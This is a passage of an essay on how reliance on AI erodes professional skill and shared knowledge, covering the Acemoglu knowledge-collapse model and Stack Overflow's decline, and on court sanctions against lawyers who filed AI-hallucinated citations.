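Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which detection software raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If that gain and the 6-point Polish loss are both real, the software raises a clinic's overall detection rate as long as it is on for more than about 43% of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the trials overstate the gain, because the doctors in the comparison groups may already have become worse at working without the software. If the true gain were 2 points, the software would have to be on for more than 75% of examinations. A hospital that always has it on, apart from rare failures, would lose little from the decline in skill.

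That reasoning applies to outages but not to checking the model's answers. The lawyer needs her skill while the model is working normally, because that is when it gives her answers to check, such as a notice period of 30 days. She also can't check the notice period with an easier skill, the way someone can check multiplication by estimating. She has to find the clause and understand it, which is most of what the model did for her.

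It makes sense to identify the parts of a skill that people need for checking a model's work and let the others fade. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because programmers can easily correct syntax errors with a search or a question to the AI. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts, which people need to supervise a model. Similarly, a lawyer could forget how to draft a standard confidentiality clause from memory, provided she could still tell when one was missing an exception.

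### Keeping the skill

Practising without the model may not preserve skill unless the practice includes feedback. After the Polish centres installed the software, their doctors performed 47% of examinations with it switched off, and their detection rate without it still fell. If the software caused the fall, unaided work alone wasn't enough to prevent it. The doctors may have lacked feedback, since nobody tells a doctor about an adenoma she has missed. A law firm can provide some feedback by having a lawyer write down the key terms of one contract in ten before she opens the model's review. She could then go back to the contract wherever the two disagree, to learn about her own mistakes as well as the model's.

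People told to work without the model may use it anyway. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants told not to use AI did so, as did about 25% in a second pilot with stricter warnings. A firm that wants its staff to practise unaided should probably switch the model off for those tasks, as the Polish centres did.

Trainees need a different remedy, because they have no skill to maintain yet. Singh and Guan recommend keeping AI use minimal in the early stages of learning and increasing it gradually. A firm can also give trainees a tool that makes them think before it answers. Yan and Gašević (2026), in *Agentivism*, cite research in which people accepted AI output less blindly when they first had to state their goals, outline an argument or compare the output with its source. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a purpose-built learning system with a plain assistant.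 Users of the learning system learned 0.56 standard deviations more, but the confidence interval was 0.10 to 1.05, so the true benefit could be small. The system also didn't clearly outperform a language model that simply played the part of a teacher.

Questioning an assistant about its work takes longer than simply accepting it, but perhaps not by much. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had the assistant write code and then asked it about the code took four and a half minutes longer than those who only had it write the code, and scored 86% instead of 39%. One group had two people and the other had four, so this is a hint at most. A firm could still easily try requiring its trainees to ask the assistant about the code it writes.

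None of this helps if firms stop hiring trainees. A firm that trains a junior lawyer may lose her to a competitor, so it has a reason to leave the training to others and have a language model do her work. A government or professional body could pay for training posts, or require firms above a certain size to offer them. But in Ide's theory, growth slows even though every novice keeps a job, so subsidizing junior posts regardless of where they are would achieve little. The subsidy would have to fund posts alongside the best practitioners, who also have the most to gain from replacing novices with a language model.

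Finally, a firm needs to know whether its staff are losing skill. Yan and Gašević argue that good work produced with AI is no longer evidence of learning, and that the real test is what people can do with less of its help. A firm can run that test with the planted errors described earlier. Suppose the lawyer catches 40% of them in her ordinary work. The firm then tells her that the next ten contracts contain errors, switches off the model and gives her enough time. If she now catches 80%, she has kept her skill but lost the habit of using it, and the firm should look at her workload and incentives. If she still catches only 40%, she needs practice or teaching, and until she has had it the firm should not rely on her to catch the model's mistakes.

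## What happens to shared knowledge

A lawyer who reads the manufacturer's supply contract learns that her client must give 90 days' notice. She may also notice that suppliers in the industry have begun to demand longer notice, and tell a colleague or write about it in a newsletter. If a language model gives her the correct notice period, she doesn't need to open the contract. Her client gets the same answer, but other lawyers don't hear about the trend from her.

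*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which very accurate AI advice can erode the general knowledge people need to use that advice. Under some conditions, this knowledge disappears altogether. The loss can happen even if each person is right to take the advice.

### Two kinds of knowledge

General knowledge, such as how diseases work and which treatments help, is useful to a whole community. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. A good decision needs both. In the main version of the model, context-specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge, because a doctor who knows every symptom but misunderstands the disease can't treat it.

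People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug wants her own software to work. If she also posts the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, she helps many strangers but gains little herself. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people ignore this benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make. AI advice replaces only the effort people make for their own benefit. When AI tells the programmer how to fix her bug, she doesn't post a solution for others.

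People gain more from studying their own case when their general knowledge is accurate. Suppose studying her own case raises a person's chance of getting the specifics right by 20 percentage points. Her chance of a good decision rises by 18 points if her general understanding is right 90% of the time, but by only 10 points if it is right half the time.

The more accurate the advice, the less a person gains from her own study. If the advice alone gets the specifics right 60% of the time, studying can add at most 40 percentage points, compared with at most 5 if the advice is right 95% of the time.

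### Keeping up with a changing world

General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases, laws and software versions appear, so a community has to keep learning just to know as much as before. The model describes this with the equation

X(t+1) = [Σ² + (X(t) + λIe)⁻¹]⁻¹.

- X(t) is the precision of general knowledge in period t, which is 1 divided by the variance of the community's best estimate. A higher X means less uncertainty.
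- e is the effort each person makes.
- λ is the precision that one unit of effort adds to general knowledge.
- I is the number of people who pool what they learn.
- Σ² is the variance that changes in the world add each period.

The equation adds the period's learning (λIe) to the existing precision, converts the total into a variance, adds Σ², and converts the result back into a precision.

Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and people's effort contributes 5 each period. If X is 5, learning raises it to 10, which is a variance of 0.1. Changes in the world then double the variance to 0.2, which brings X back to 5. Now suppose AI advice halves the contribution from people's effort to 2.5. X falls to 4.3 after one period and 4.0 after two, and settles near 3.9.

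That is a modest loss. In the model, the community's estimate is good enough if it falls within one unit of the truth, and the chance of that drops from 97.5% to 95.2%. But a lower X also reduces the reward for effort, so people learn even less and X falls again.

### When erosion becomes collapse

Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward. In the model, the cost of effort e is e^α/α, where α is greater than 1. When the reward for effort falls by 1%, effort falls by about 1/(α − 1) percent, a number economists call the elasticity of effort. General knowledge can collapse to zero if this elasticity is above 4, meaning α is below 1.25.

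The threshold comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain general knowledge, X. When X is small, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X², while the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X. If X falls to a quarter of its previous level, maintenance takes 1/16 as much effort, and the reward halves. If the elasticity of effort with respect to reward is 4, halving the reward cuts effort to 1/16, which is just enough to maintain X. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to 1/32, so X keeps falling. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls only to 1/8, and X recovers.

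The table continues the earlier example with an elasticity of 5. For simplicity, it assumes that every unit of effort helps a person equally with her own case.

| Cut in effort caused directly by AI | X if effort then stays constant | X if effort also responds to falling knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 0 |

In this example, the direct cut has to reach about 88% before knowledge collapses from its original level. With an elasticity of 3, even the 90% cut would leave X at about 1.5.

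An elasticity above 4 also creates a tipping point. A community that starts with very little general knowledge can lose all of it, while a better-informed community with the same AI keeps most of what it knows. The tipping point rises as the AI becomes more accurate, until a community can lose all its general knowledge no matter how much it starts with.

### Why better grounding doesn't solve this

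In the model, the advice is unbiased, people know how precise it is, and it stays just as precise while general knowledge disappears. The harm comes from accurate answers, whereas the original worry was about answers not tied to verified facts, so grounding alone can't remove it. For example, a lawyer has even less reason to read a contract if a tool quotes the correct clause every time.

More accurate advice improves decisions immediately, but Acemoglu and colleagues find that welfare first rises with accuracy and then falls, once the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain. This is true even when the elasticity is below 4, although knowledge then shrinks gradually, without a sudden collapse.

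The result relies heavily on the assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. This seems reasonable for a doctor who has to interpret a recommendation. It fits the manufacturer less well, because he can act on "give notice by 31 January" without knowing any contract law. The AI would still need current general knowledge to give him the right date.

### Stack Overflow, Reddit and Wikipedia

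*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that programmers now ask fewer than 1,000 new questions a month on Stack Overflow, based on counts from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (launch of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

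The counts leave out deleted questions and vary with the date of the query. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), for example, gives 25,566 for December 2024. These differences are far too small to change the overall pattern.

The decline began long before ChatGPT, and many users blame moderators who closed questions quickly and treated beginners harshly. But between the peak and ChatGPT's launch, the number of questions fell by only about 7% a year. At that rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. Harsh moderation may have mattered more once people had somewhere else to ask.

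An early study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% compared with other platforms within six months of ChatGPT's release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the largest drops were in the most widely used programming languages. One would expect AI to help most with these languages because it has the most training text for them.

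Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, dispute such estimates. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for information, including ones for legal advice and technical support, with 90 hobby communities. Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities from the winter and spring before ChatGPT's launch to the same months afterwards. The data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. They repeated the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because posting trends in different kinds of communities were already diverging.

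This is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the 25% estimate, but drift is a much less plausible explanation for a 99% fall in under four years. The main Reddit comparison also covers only the first six months, when fewer people used AI. Still, it shows that people don't automatically stop asking each other for help when a chatbot can answer, so the decline of a programming site is a poor guide to what will happen to legal or medical advice.

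The questions that remain on Stack Overflow are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI to classify 54,600 questions about Python. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of advanced questions rose from about 15% to 54%, while the share of basic ones fell from a third to 7%. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in topics that already had plenty of material. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists.

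That is true of its share, but probably not of the amount. If the Python shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,400 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a similarly hopeful finding by Neha Sharma and Li. Using data up to 2023, they found that questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9% after ChatGPT's debut, or about 1,672 a month, which is more than the total number of questions the site now receives each month.

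There is less evidence about Wikipedia. Lyu and colleagues studied contributions to it after ChatGPT's release. Acemoglu and colleagues, two of whom worked on that study, say people read and write articles less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Ibrahim and Zaki call the effects on contributions "bounded". Neither description suggests a decline nearly as large as Stack Overflow's.

Question counts also can't show whether knowledge is disappearing or moving. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), a critical appraisal of the knowledge-collapse model, points out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where it still exists but other people can't find it. Stack Overflow argues that people are using its knowledge in new ways. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says that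 64% of respondents to its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions, while developers report using the site to verify AI answers. It adds that its content helps train and improve AI models.

In the model, general knowledge goes out of date, as it does in software, though old answers can remain useful for years. Cornelißen notes that people used to comment on a public answer to warn that it no longer worked from, say, version 3 onwards. With fewer than 1,000 new questions a month, the site is much less likely to collect such warnings.

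### Would people really stop learning?

An elasticity above 4 means that if the reward for effort falls by 10%, people cut their effort by at least a third. Nobody has estimated this elasticity, which Kallel and El Louadi call the "unmeasured linchpin" of the theory. They expect it to differ between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held liable for mistakes, so they will probably keep learning even when AI gives good advice. Someone who answers strangers' questions for free has fewer reasons to keep learning.

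Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this for medicine, where compulsory training sets a minimum. But training doesn't guarantee that a professional will examine each case. The lawyer can keep her licence while approving a draft without opening the contract, but reading contracts is how she would notice the trend in notice periods.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest tracking how much staff contribute to shared repositories and documentation as firms introduce AI assistants at different times. This would be useful, but it would show only visible contributions and short-run responses, while the theory depends on what people do over many years.

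In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects to the assumption that everyone responds alike to better AI advice. She draws on research into why humans live long past childbearing age. One explanation is that grandmothers help to feed and teach the young. Robbins argues that societies similarly have senior experts who devote themselves to preserving knowledge and passing it on. These experts aren't working for the private benefit that AI replaces, so they don't stop when its advice improves.

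With such experts in the model, shared knowledge no longer collapses to zero. If everyone else stops learning but the experts still contribute 0.5 each period, a tenth of the original total, X settles at 2 when Σ² is 0.1. The community's general estimate is then good enough about 84% of the time, compared with 97.5% originally. A small group can preserve this much because a smaller stock takes much less effort to maintain.

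It is less clear that such experts would keep contributing. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, who followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that high-reputation users withdrew at an accelerating rate. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) found that people who mainly answered questions wrote far fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, while people who mainly asked questions began to answer more.

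Those experts were volunteers, and some may have left because they had fewer interesting questions to answer. Robbins wants paid positions in medicine, law, engineering and education for people who evaluate and correct AI-generated knowledge. Pay would give them a stronger reason to stay. But today's experts will retire, and their replacements need training that Ide fears automation will weaken.

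### When AI discovers things itself

In the main version of the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's most vulnerable assumption and cite AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are available to all biologists.

Acemoglu and colleagues relax the assumption in an extension on synthetic data, which AI generates without human learning. They add a constant amount to each period's contribution to general knowledge, which has the same effect as Robbins's experts. General knowledge no longer falls to zero, and more of it survives when the AI contributes more. More accurate personal advice still reduces general knowledge, because people cut their own effort. Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to help most where a machine can check the results, as in games and formal proofs, and much less where it can't.

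Mathematics in 2026 is a good test. The AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis counts as general knowledge because it is public and settled a question that mattered to a whole field. Simpler proofs soon followed, which shows that it also gave people something to build on. This matches the model, in which more general knowledge makes human effort more worthwhile.

The assumption that AI contributes nothing is therefore false in mathematics. The extension may also be too pessimistic there, because it holds AI's contribution constant while AI's advice improves. The progress that improves the advice can also lead to more discoveries. If AI's discoveries grow faster than human effort falls, general knowledge will increase.

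This result is much harder to extend to contracts. A proof checker can confirm a theorem without any evidence from outside mathematics, but confirming that suppliers have started to demand longer notice requires looking at recent contracts. An AI that reviews thousands of them could spot the trend sooner than any lawyer. But the contracts are confidential, and the firm that owns the review may prefer to keep the findings to itself, so AI can discover general knowledge in such fields without it being shared.

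### AI trained on beliefs it has influenced

A language model's answers can also end up in the training data of later models, because people repeat them on the web and developers train new models on that text. In experiments summarised by Kallel and El Louadi, Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse and gradually lose the rarest patterns in the original data.

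Language models already guess most about rare facts. If a model invents a notice period and ten websites repeat it, the claim looks well established in the text the next model draws on. Nothing in that text shows that all ten copies come from one guess. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content soon after ChatGPT's release, which helps keep its answers independent, though Han and colleagues note that enforcement is imperfect. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that the share of AI-written posts on Reddit rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones.

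*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this feedback mathematically. In its model, each person starts with one imperfect observation of the truth, then repeatedly moves towards the opinions of the people she listens to. An AI takes a weighted average of everyone's opinions and feeds it back to them. The best possible outcome is a consensus that gives every original observation equal weight.

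Suppose one group is twice as large as another, and people are four times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to a member of the other. A fair consensus would give the larger group 67% of the weight. Without AI, the larger group gets 75%, because its members mostly reinforce each other's views. Suppose both groups then start using an AI whose training text represents them fairly. The smaller group gives the AI 90% of the weight in each new opinion, while the larger group gives it 10%.

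| Arrangement | Larger group's weight in the consensus |
|---|---|
| Fair average | 67% |
| No AI | 75% |
| AI that keeps 10% of its previous answer at each update | 77% |
| AI that keeps 90% of its previous answer at each update | 70% |

The slow AI helps because it preserves more of what people believed before they influenced one another. The fast one mostly repeats opinions that people have already copied from each other and from the AI itself. (The group sizes and weights are invented, but the results follow from the paper's equations.)

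The paper's main theorem shows that if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, practically no choice of training weights gives better results across a whole range of such situations than having no AI. If it updates more slowly, some choices do. Specialised AIs that each learned about a single topic from the people with first-hand knowledge of it improved the consensus on every topic, however fast they updated. Replacing them with one general AI made the consensus worse on at least one topic.

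Faster updates keep a model current, an advantage this theory leaves out because people in it receive no new observations after the start. In reality, a slowly updated model may miss last month's change in the law. Grounding also helps with this problem, though not with the one in the knowledge-collapse model. For example, an AI that reads the signed contract gets a fact that no earlier chatbot has influenced.

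### Less precise advice or better sharing

One of two remedies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose for knowledge collapse is to make AI advice less precise by adding random noise, so that people have more reason to learn for themselves. If general knowledge is already too low, a regulator would first suspend the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then allow advice again with a permanent limit on its precision.

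People make worse decisions in the meantime. Advice with a precision of 4 is close enough to the truth about 95% of the time, and adding enough noise to reduce the precision to 1 lowers that to 68%. The model also understates the harm of a suspension. It ranks policies by their average results over an infinite future, so a suspension of any finite length doesn't affect the ranking, even though it matters to a patient who needs advice during that period.

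The remedy also works only if people notice that the advice has become worse. In the model, they know exactly how precise it is and adjust their effort. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed about four in five of the wrong answers they consulted. If people don't notice errors, adding noise to the advice could produce more mistakes and very little extra learning. An AI that openly declines some questions seems a safer way to leave people some things to work out themselves.

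Kallel and El Louadi doubt that governments could enforce a limit. No company wants to make its product worse than its competitors', accuracy is hard to define across many tasks, and countries would have to verify each other's compliance. They think rules within a single profession, or compulsory warnings, would be more realistic.

The other remedy is to improve how people pool what they learn, which raises I in the equation. Better pooling always raises welfare in the model, and Kallel and El Louadi also prefer this remedy. But to prevent collapse, pooling has to grow very quickly as AI becomes more precise. With an elasticity of 5 and an already large community, each extra unit of AI precision requires about 12 times as much pooling. AI could supply some of this by making general knowledge easier to find and combine.

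Sharing knowledge also takes time, and the writer seldom benefits. In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues for public and community institutions that reward people for checking claims as well as for making new ones. He expects resistance because many businesses earn money by keeping information private. Stack Overflow is testing an exchange where AI agents can share and verify solutions. If it works, it could publish fixes that would otherwise stay in private chats, though agents that verify one another's answers may make the same mistakes.

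As a simpler first step, a firm can follow Cornelißen's advice to write down any solution from an AI chat that took more than five minutes to find, and to ask questions about open-source software in public forums. Kallel and El Louadi point out that AI can help with the writing, which can raise λ, the amount that each unit of effort adds to general knowledge. In the earlier example, if AI halves people's effort but doubles λ, they still contribute 5 each period and X stays at 5. The lawyer, for example, could have a model draft a short note on the longer notice periods she has seen, with the clients' names removed. She would need to have read enough contracts to notice the trend, and to check the note against them before publishing it.

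## Who answers for the errors

If the lawyer publishes that note without checking it and the figures are wrong, her readers will blame her, not the model. Judges will also hold her responsible for anything she files in court. Court cases are the best public evidence of what happens when people don't check a model's work, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation and judges describe the errors in their decisions.

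### One brief, from prompt to sanction

In January 2026, Richard Rollo, a partner at the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, was defending his clients' win in a dispute over legal fees in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm hadn't approved for general use. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training.

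Rollo used the tool to help draft and condense the arguments in a brief. He assigned a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying them himself.

According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, Rollo's side filed the brief on 22 January. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers told the court that it contained fabricated citations, quotations and statements of law. On 28 January, Rollo admitted that he had used a generative AI tool and hadn't verified the citations. He attributed the oversight to the paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief.

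The correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, people who manage something on others' behalf, almost always have a financial stake aligned with what they manage. *Perconti* is a real case about using corporate funds for personal benefit, but it doesn't contain that principle. Software that compares quotations with their sources could have caught a false quotation in the original brief, but would have missed the same sentence in the corrected one because it was no longer in quotation marks.

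The next day, Rollo complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. He insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. Will replied in her order of 1 July that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations. She ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why she shouldn't sanction them, and asked who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether Rollo had read the cited decisions before he corrected the brief.

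In November, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself and spared the firm because of its policy and training. She didn't send him on a course, since he had already taken several and helped run the firm's own. His clients had won their fee dispute in February.

This case is hard to blame on ignorance. Rollo knew that models invent things, and his firm had written a sensible rule about it. But no one opened *Perconti*, even after the other side pointed out the problem.

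### What a signature certifies

Under the Delaware court's Rule 11, anyone who presents a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments "are warranted by existing law". Will wrote that a lawyer can't meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". The signer has formal authority over the brief, and the court treats her as if she also had real authority over every sentence.

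Judges applied this principle to language models early. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case of the six fake citations, the lawyers stood by the citations when challenged and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

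Florida has since spelled out the duty in more detail. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) added a clause under which everyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The clause took effect on 15 June and applies to both lawyers and people representing themselves. After hearing from the signer, judges can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissing the case.

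Signers in Florida already represented that, to the best of their knowledge, there were good grounds for the document. The new clause has no such qualification, so a lawyer who cites an invented case has made a false representation even if she honestly believes the case is real. The judge can presumably consider her honesty when setting the penalty. The clause is less clear about errors like Rollo's. A reference to *Perconti* can be correct in every detail while the sentence it supports is false, and a judge would have to decide whether that counts as citing the case accurately.

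The Florida court also stopped lower courts from requiring people to disclose AI use. That seems right, because a judge who learns that a model helped with a brief still doesn't know which citations to doubt, and the disclosure would soon appear on most briefs. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

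A signature protects other people only if the signer has checked the document. In a murder appeal described in KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, the defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, had ChatGPT prepare the main brief. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) summarises the court's order. The brief contained testimony from four invented witnesses, two of them police officers, and attributed false testimony to real people. It also misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions. Aarons admitted that he hadn't verified the facts or the law before signing, and hadn't told his client. A search of the trial record, which is the first thing an appeal lawyer needs to know, would have shown him that the witnesses were invented. His client had far more to lose and no practical way to check the brief.

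### What penalties depend on

Penalties in 2026 ranged from small fines to the end of a career. Law Times (2026), in *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs*, describes what one tracking service called Canada's largest costs order over AI-fabricated citations. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) describes the harshest of the five outcomes below. The Ninth Circuit case comes from Vaquill, which sells legal data and has analysed many of the orders.

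| Case | Penalty | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware fee dispute | $2,500 | The signer's first correction left false statements in place |
| New Mexico murder appeal | $5,000, contempt of court and referral to the disciplinary board | The lawyer hadn't told his client |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, US Ninth Circuit | $2,500 for each lawyer and six months' suspension from that court | The lawyers didn't disclose the AI use when they first corrected the errors |
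| Law Society Tribunal, Ontario | C$31,150 in costs | The lawyer was already suspended and was fighting the suspension |
| Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, UK | Removal from the register of foreign lawyers | The lawyer also had a criminal conviction |

The last two penalties are less comparable with the others than they appear. The Ontario tribunal made the lawyer, Shahryar Mazaheri, pay the full costs of his motions and treated his use of AI as an aggravating factor. The UK tribunal said that either Abishek Kumar's false citations or his conviction for employing someone with no right to work would have been enough to strike him off.

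Judges often punish how a lawyer responds to an error more than the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another case on Vaquill's list, the Fifth Circuit wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Kumar admitted using AI after the regulator found his false citations, then used AI again to write the email explaining them, and that email contained more false citations. In a case that Brinsa describes, the US Justice Department's misconduct office found that a government lawyer had intentionally breached his duty of candour by telling a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without mentioning AI.

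This gives lawyers a good reason to admit false citations quickly but less reason to check for them before filing, because they may expect a light penalty if they apologise well.

### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the main database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. He includes decisions in which a court did more than mention the use of AI in passing and found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total was 2,334 in late November 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May.

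Only some of the 2,334 entries involve lawyers who were punished. Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. It found a professional sanction in only 116 of the lawyers' cases. Where judges ordered a lawyer to pay, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though some of these amounts include the other side's legal fees.

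The count also isn't an error rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares an earlier count of about 955 American cases with some 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, and gets roughly one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the true number of errors is almost certainly higher, because some go unnoticed. The denominator is wrong too, since it includes lawsuits in which nobody used a language model or cited any cases. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs people have filed, or how many contained unnoticed errors.

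Scientific papers give some idea of how many false citations go unnoticed when there is no opponent to check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that at least 146,932 of the references from 2025 were hallucinated. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. This total can't be compared directly with the total for courts, because one counts references and the other counts decisions. But a litigant can win by exposing a false citation, while a journal's reviewer gains almost nothing by finding one.

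*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports on a separate search of published judgments that also found other kinds of problems. In one case, a police officer had given Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked it for a victim statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The appeal judges let the offender's four-year sentence stand but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Checking citations would not have revealed any problem with the statement.

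### Have sanctions reduced the number of cases?

The number of cases has started to fall. Robert cites Charlotin's figures for 2026: 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter's total would be about 200.

Part of that decline will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and late November, but he had found only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. Decisions also lag behind filings. Rollo's brief was ten months old when Will fined him, so a change in lawyers' behaviour this autumn may not show up until next year.

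If the fall is real, sanctions may not have caused it. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and the timing supports him. Judges have fined lawyers publicly since 2023, yet Vaquill counted 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But more lawyers were using AI, and the increase might have been steeper without the fines.

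Another explanation is that the remaining errors are harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. Tom Macintosh Zheng, who tracks Canadian cases, told Law Times that he expects the problem to get worse despite heavier penalties, because newer models produce more realistic citations. He had counted 87 Canadian decisions in 2025 and 74 in roughly the first half of 2026.

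Quarterly figures that separate lawyers from people representing themselves would help to show whether a fall in errors came from deterrence or from better models. Better models should reduce errors in both groups. Fines and suspensions should have more effect on lawyers, who read about them and have licences to lose. If errors fell much faster among lawyers, deterrence would be the more likely cause.

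Simple arithmetic suggests that fines alone are a weak deterrent. Suppose checking every citation in a brief costs $900 of a lawyer's time, one brief in ten contains a false citation, and a check catches 95% of these. Suppose also that opponents notice half of the false citations that reach them. Checking then saves the lawyer, on average,

0.1 × 0.95 × 0.5 × penalty.

With the median penalty of $3,000, the expected penalty for not checking is about $140. The penalty would have to reach about $19,000 before checking paid for itself. Apart from the median, these figures are invented. A lawyer who checks is therefore probably thinking of her client, her reputation or her licence. But if checking cost $50, a penalty of about $1,050 would be enough. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind Hicks's article, offers free tools that check AI's work against real court records, and these may do more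 good than larger fines. They also help people who can't afford a lawyer. These people make up most of Charlotin's cases and may have no other way to look up a decision.

### Errors that no opponent checks

Most legal work never goes before a court. If the lawyer's review wrongly includes a requirement that the manufacturer give 30 days' notice, the supplier won't correct it, because the mistake benefits the supplier.

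In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. The government paid about A$440,000 for the report and published it. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited a nonexistent book and attributed it to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o system. The government department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

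The errors came to light because a reader happened to know what his colleague had written. If the invented book had been attributed to a more obscure author, it might still be in the report. The refund is a poor measure of harm, since the price of a report has little to do with how much a wrong policy would harm the people it affects. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, describes a later, similar embarrassment over hallucinations at another large consultancy.

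After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. He relied on its answer that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same site, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

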